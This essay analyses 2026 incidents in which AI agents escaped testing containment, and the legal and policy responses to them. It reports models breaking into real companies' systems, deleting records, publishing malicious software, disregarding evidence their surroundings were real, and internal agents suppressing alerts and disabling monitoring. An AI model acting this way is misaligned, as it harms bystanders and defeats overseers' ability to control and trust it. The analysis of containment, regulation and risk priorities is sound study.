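OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July, found a fourth in August, and published an assessment in September of why its models had behaved as they did.

| Model | Harm to outsiders | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026, after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
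| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Stopped once it realised they were real, though perhaps by luck |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Disregarded strong evidence that its surroundings were real |

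The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. The instructions told each model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's products, as is usual in tests of hacking ability.

The first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000 that Anthropic checked, or roughly one in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it gets the chance, because it may have had no such chance in many of the other runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

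Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. These findings are Anthropic's own, but METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### A dangerous model or a careless test

Supporters of general assessment can argue that an assessor of applications would have had nothing to examine. The prototype had no customers and no intended purpose in the product-law sense, and Hugging Face was a bystander, not a user. Someone examining the developer might have noticed the danger, because there were warnings inside the company. Greenblatt reports from an OpenAI presentation that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

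The other reading is that these incidents happened in a very specific context, with a test, a network connection and a set of permissions. Dubach stresses that an agent system was involved, "not only a model". In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says the break-in is more about containment than about the attacker, and thinks decades-old security practice still determines how such cases turn out. An engineer could treat the evaluation itself as an application. Its purpose is to measure hacking ability, its most obvious hazard is that the model hacks a real target, and the first safeguard to check is the network.

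Anthropic has held something close to both views. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it relied too much on those statements. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. McKerchar wrote his commentary the day after the July announcement, so it doesn't cover the later reassessment.

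Anthropic still believes that none of the four would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. It also built a simulated version of the faulty exercise, in which Mythos 5 would do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. If a company ran 10,000 such tests and left ten of them connected by mistake, it could expect eight harmful incidents with a model like Mythos 5 and three with a newer one. Catching nine of the ten faulty connections would reduce those figures to 0.8 and 0.3.

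On these numbers, the network check helps more than the better model does, but it can't help when testers connect the model to the internet on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at UK AISI in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access.

Assessing the models did not catch the problem in time either. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe because none had combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution. Model assessment therefore would not necessarily have prevented the harm, though assessing the developer's test set-ups might have.

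Both companies' incidents are also awkward for supporters of general assessment, because they happened during capability evaluations, the method those supporters recommend, with the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

How much care is ordinary depends on what is being tested, so "ordinary care" doesn't settle the matter in favour of the other side. Biological laboratories choose their containment according to how dangerous the organism is. Similarly, a network secure enough for testing a translation model may be inadequate for testing hundreds of cooperating agents that are skilled at hacking. A company can't know how secure its network needs to be without assessing the model first.

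### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

The suit uses two general laws that long predate modern AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conditions that endanger health or interfere with the use of property for a considerable number of people. Neither requires the state to show that anyone bought a product. The families in the chatbot suits have to link a particular design to a particular injury, whereas Bonta can challenge the way OpenAI runs its tests.

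The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This claim depends on both the specific context and the models' general risk, because the flawed environment made an attack foreseeable only given what OpenAI knew about its models. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

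Bonta also alleges deception, because OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control. This may be the easier allegation to prove, both for him and for the eight states suing over ChatGPT.

The nuisance claim is more ambitious. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the complaint argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time. A judge would have to accept that this continuing risk, and not just the damage so far, interferes with the public's rights. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

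*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Calling the problem common to all laboratories could hurt OpenAI's case, since a problem that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee. But Anthropic discovered its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, so they aren't evidence of what OpenAI should have known in early July.

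Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the practices he objects to. Those remedies matter more than the standard penalty under the Unfair Competition Law, which is at most $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer the company had misled.

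Fifteen other states have also jointly demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says it never meant to release the main model, so even officials pursuing the company can slip into describing a model as a product.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced by US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would give product law a larger role. It would class AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. That would settle an argument that has held up the chatbot cases, but it fits the break-in less well. OpenAI's testers had deliberately removed safeguards to see what the models could do, so the natural complaint is about the company's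 failure to contain the result rather than the models' design. Negligence law already covers that kind of carelessness, although American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

### The research exemption in Europe

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it reaches the market or goes into service. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dispute.

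The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Nobody intended these agents to leave the simulation. On a literal reading, a company that lets its agents out by accident may have no duties under the Act, even though it would have them if it had planned a trial among real people.

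A broad reading of the exemption would also be strange because the Act requires tests of the most powerful models. If the exemption covered everything that happens during those tests, a developer would have to run them but would have no duty under the Act to protect bystanders from them. The exemption does specify that other EU law still applies.

The European Commission may be able to avoid arguing over whether an unreleased prototype falls under the Act. Both companies sell powerful models in the EU and have continuing duties for them, so the Commission could ask whether their security and risk management are adequate for those models, and use the incidents as evidence. Its AI Office sent both companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*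 (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

That route would work better for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which became products, than for OpenAI's prototype. Timing could also be a problem, because the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026, after the break-in had ended.

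In *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, Faisal (2026) reports, from Bloomberg's account of 4 December, that the European Commission could open formal proceedings against the two companies in December 2026, though the decision may slip into January. These would be the first proceedings under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which allow fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two days after Bloomberg's account, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

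### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use an unreleased model for months to write code and run experiments, like the internal coding agent in the earlier example. Unlike a test, this use may have no set end, and it can give the model access to much more than a test normally would. According to Boone's account of California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which is worrying even if nobody outside the company was harmed.

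California's SB 53 comes closest to covering this, because it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use. Its duty to report incidents is narrower, since loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face probably wouldn't qualify on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count without any injury, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that secretly disabled its monitoring might trigger a report even though an attack on another company did not. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents of unauthorised access to become more frequent, and want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious ones.

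The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided that these processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that only sorts the developer's meeting notes would be exempt, but one that writes much of the code behind a public chatbot might not be, because the chatbot depends on its work.

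General law also applies inside a company, but it has gaps. American computer crime law mostly requires that a person broke in knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to show when an AI agent did so against its developer's wishes. Negligence law is little help if an agent damages only its developer's own systems, because the developer is the victim and has little reason to tell anyone.

Outside assessors have begun to fill some of the gap through voluntary agreements with developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed companies rather than particular models, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend for regulation. According to The Decoder, the report documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour across the major companies. METR has since urged developers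 to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. The pilot took place months before the break-in and evidently did not prevent it. METR also has no legal power to demand access, so a developer that does not want problems found or disclosed can decline.

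## Which harms get priority

An outside assessor with a month inside an AI company might have to choose between searching its agents' records for signs of a coming disaster and searching its customers' conversations for people already in trouble. Governments face the same choice, with more money and more harms to consider.

Assessment by application tends to put identifiable people first, because a court needs an injured plaintiff, such as a rejected applicant in a discrimination case. It also protects rights, which don't fit easily into a sum of expected harm. An employer that rejects a woman because of her sex can't excuse itself by showing that its software helped a thousand other applicants. General assessment tends to put rare and very large losses first, although nobody can name the victims in advance.

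### The same number of deaths

In an example with invented figures, AI carries a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people. Failures in thousands of ordinary AI products, such as bad advice and missed crises, kill 10,000 people a year.

Catastrophe: 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths a year

Products: 10,000 deaths a year

Over 50 years the products would kill 500,000 people. The catastrophe would probably kill nobody in that time, because there is a 95 per cent chance that it would not happen (0.999⁵⁰). A government that spent those years trying to prevent it would have little to show voters, whether or not its work had made any difference.

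With pooled data, an agency could estimate the product deaths fairly well, but the 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe is a judgement. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1 per cent, expected deaths average 37,000 a year, so uncertainty alone is no reason to care less about the catastrophe. A better reason to care less is that people who study catastrophes often chose the subject because they already thought one likely, so their estimates may be too high.

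*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, would dismiss long-range forecasts that have low confidence scores. But an official who ignores a 0.1 per cent annual risk is in effect treating it as zero, which is a more confident forecast. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites failed predictions, such as a 1964 magazine claim that the world had entered an age of famine. These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who says doom is certain, but they are weak evidence against a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, because even if that estimate were right, 999 years out of 1,000 would on average pass without a catastrophe.

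Every death is irreversible, so the two cases differ in how they affect the survivors. Hospitals and governments can keep functioning with 10,000 scattered deaths a year, but ten million deaths at once might overwhelm them and cause many more that the estimate leaves out. Even so, the catastrophe would kill about one person in 800, whereas extinction would kill everyone and deprive every later generation of life. An argument for accepting almost any sacrifice to prevent extinction therefore doesn't automatically apply to a smaller disaster.

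The risks also fall on different people. If a billion people use the products, each has a one in 100,000 chance of dying from them in a year, but gets some benefit and may be able to stop using them. The catastrophe exposes all eight billion people to a risk of about one in 800,000 each, including those who have never used AI and have no say in how companies build it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that wealthy people in the global North often decide which risk matters most. It quotes a warning against "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and gives the example of misinformation in Kenya that predates language models. The objection is fair, though a pandemic might also do the most damage where hospitals are weakest.

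Governments can reduce product deaths by trial and error, counting the deaths each year and improving the safeguards. But they can't tell from a count of deaths whether a safeguard has halved a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, so they could spend money for decades on one that doesn't work.

The cost of each safeguard may matter more than any of this:

| Invented safeguard | Cost a year | Expected deaths prevented a year | Cost per death prevented |
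|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis detectors that prevent a fifth of product deaths | $1 billion | 2,000 | $500,000 |
| Testing and security that cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth | $200 million | 1,000 | $200,000 |

The testing prevents fewer deaths but is better value. If the true chance of catastrophe were 0.01 per cent, the testing would prevent only 100 expected deaths, at $2 million each, and the detectors would be better value. The two are equally good value at 0.04 per cent. A government with $1.2 billion could buy both, but an official with money for just one only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 0.04 per cent.

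A safeguard may also fail because other countries don't adopt it. A paper from the Hoover Institution argues that no country acting alone can limit what AI can do, because the knowledge is public and the computing power is for sale. If foreign developers would build the same dangerous model anyway, the testing might cut the risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth, and its cost would again rise to $2 million per death prevented. Rules on how people in one country use AI depend less on what other countries do.

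### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and added that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. He appealed to a basic principle of risk management, that the worse an outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

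Others have made the distraction claim for different reasons, which concern public debate, policymakers' resources, or regulation. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that public debate should concentrate on "real challenges" because the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead. TechTarget's *AI existential risk* reports AI ethicist Abhishek Gupta's objection that stories of doom use up time and resources that policymakers need. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) says catastrophic language gets in the way of "nuanced, sector-specific regulation".

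Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public worry. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with opening texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content rather than tone.

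Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
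| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The last three rows don't show the consistent falls expected if the headlines had distracted people. Only one result is a fall, and it narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). Study 3, the largest, didn't reproduce it. Whatever they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

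The paper's title slightly overstates these results. The two estimates for impact average to a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so a small effect remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely, at least just after someone has read a few headlines. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes much too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

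Ratings don't show how people would trade one kind of harm off against the other. A participant can rate both nine out of ten, but a ministry has to divide a limited budget between them. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank the harms and measured whether they would sign a petition. Both measures are closer to a real choice, but the paper's main text doesn't report either result. An experiment with headlines also couldn't detect the effect of several years of coverage, or of lobbying that most voters never hear about.

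In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI more readily. They also argue that campaigns about extinction haven't mobilised the public for long. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they have a professional interest in the question. If they are right, people who fear a catastrophe may have a practical reason to talk about everyday harm.

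The claim about institutions remains largely untested. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument that influential policy agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. To test the claim about institutions, researchers could record how many staff, grants and hearings governments devote to each kind of harm before and after a surge of warnings about catastrophe. They would need totals as well as shares, because a share can fall while the total rises. If a regulator's staff grew from 100 to 200 and the number working on consumer harm rose from 60 to 80, the share working on consumer harm would fall from 60 to 40 per cent despite the 20 additional staff.

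### Political attention in 2026

The most drastic American proposal of 2026, a bill to ban superintelligence, concerns catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September and said its purpose was to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". They also referred to the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

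A summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the AI that the bill would outlaw in two ways. The first definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

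The definition based on human performance could cover some models already on sale, depending on what counts as "a broad range". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) makes this objection in its title. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, but that would be hard to define too. Lorica asks whether the ban would cover a developer that used a coding agent to improve its training process, or let the agent run experiments and pick the best result.

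The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. In March Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law that protected workers' well-being, privacy and civil rights as well as humanity's future. Under the September bill, the agency's tasks mainly concern dangerous capabilities and superintelligence. Supporters of the distraction claim could cite this change, but two bills from one senator are very little evidence, and the second doesn't withdraw the first.

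Governments still act on everyday harms from AI. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over its claims about ChatGPT's safety, and the EU's ban on "nudifier" tools took effect in December. The EU delayed its high-risk rules because standards were late, not because its priorities had changed.

Polls show widespread worry about AI without establishing which harm worries people most. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought development was too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Someone might say "too fast" because they worry about superintelligence or about their job. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are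 negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). Hoes and Gilardi's participants were more worried about immediate harm, but they answered two years before AI agents broke into real companies' computers. The Quinnipiac question doesn't show whether that ranking has changed, because it covers only one danger.

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, recommends spending most time and money on urgent harms because resources are limited, and dealing with existential risk later. It relies on a forecast that dangerous AI is remote, and says there is "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents are close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That forecast is now less convincing. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, though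 people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of changes. The case for putting urgent harms first now needs a different argument, such as that work on them is better value for money.

A year later, Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* called for a general law instead of a ranking of harms. It criticised the EU's AI Act and parts of a Biden administration order for setting arbitrary thresholds. It recommended setting international rules, keeping human decision-makers accountable, giving the people AI affects a role, and learning from finance and accounting. In September 2026, part of the Brookings podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* discussed whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats.

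### Who gains from each emphasis

Investors in AI companies, such as a16z, have an obvious reason to prefer rules on how AI is used. Perault, who made a16z's case for such rules, compares models to the protocols behind the internet, which lawmakers left alone while they regulated browsers and websites. Companies that use AI may want rules on other people's uses. A bank, for instance, might welcome tough penalties for AI fraud but resist new duties on its own loan decisions.

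A large developer may prefer a law with a high threshold for catastrophe. Anthropic's draft federal bill would not cover the 10,000 product deaths in the invented example. Developers that face lawsuits over chatbots could benefit if Congress thought such a law was enough. But Anthropic has proposed a lower compute threshold that it expects to affect itself more than most developers, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone.

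Some critics suspect that developers talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and attracts investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investors, and the rush to build more AI then made people worry. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harm. It also notes that companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands.

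Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, draws the opposite conclusion from developers' warnings. Baird argues that industries don't usually lobby for their own regulation, so when they do, the debate about whether government should act ought to be over. This also goes too far, because an established company can gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That objection applies less to employees who support a ban. Cappelletti quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who back the Sanders bill, which would stop much of their employers' most important work.

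Researchers and campaigners have interests too. Safety groups raise money by warning of catastrophe, specialists in present harms compete for some of the same grants, and Brookings discloses that Meta is one of its donors. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but knowing about them can help a reader decide what to check. For example, if an investor says existing law is enough, the reader can look for harms that no law covers, and if a developer proposes a threshold, the reader can ask what happens to people harmed by systems below it.

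### Sharing reports and auditors

Incident reporting could serve both priorities. One office could receive reports of a chatbot user's death and of an agent that disabled its own monitoring, record which model was involved, and tell other companies that use it. The office would still need different specialists for each case. It would need health data and a comparison group, as well as the chat logs, to investigate the death. Investigating the agent would require engineers who can reconstruct an attack, and the office might have to keep some findings secret because, as Lorica points out, publishing details of an incident could help attackers.

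Outside audits could be shared in the same way. Baird wants Congress to require independent reviewers inside AI companies immediately, without waiting for the commission. A reviewer with access to a developer's records could check both its agents and its handling of suicidal users, if the law authorized both. Who pays the reviewer matters in either case. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage investments got top grades. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail and uses independent standards.

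*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that preventing present harm can also reduce the damage from a catastrophe. If AI-generated lies made people distrust health officials, more people might ignore official advice in a pandemic. In the invented example, distrust that raised the death toll from 10 million to 12 million would add 2,000 expected deaths a year. Measures that restored trust would prevent those deaths as well as the everyday harm the lies do.

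The priorities still conflict in places. An inspector who is checking a hiring tool can't run a hacking test at the same time, and legislators have limited time in session. Some safeguards against catastrophe also do a little everyday harm. To catch attackers who split up their requests, a company may have to keep and search the conversations of millions of honest users, including things some of them have told no one else.
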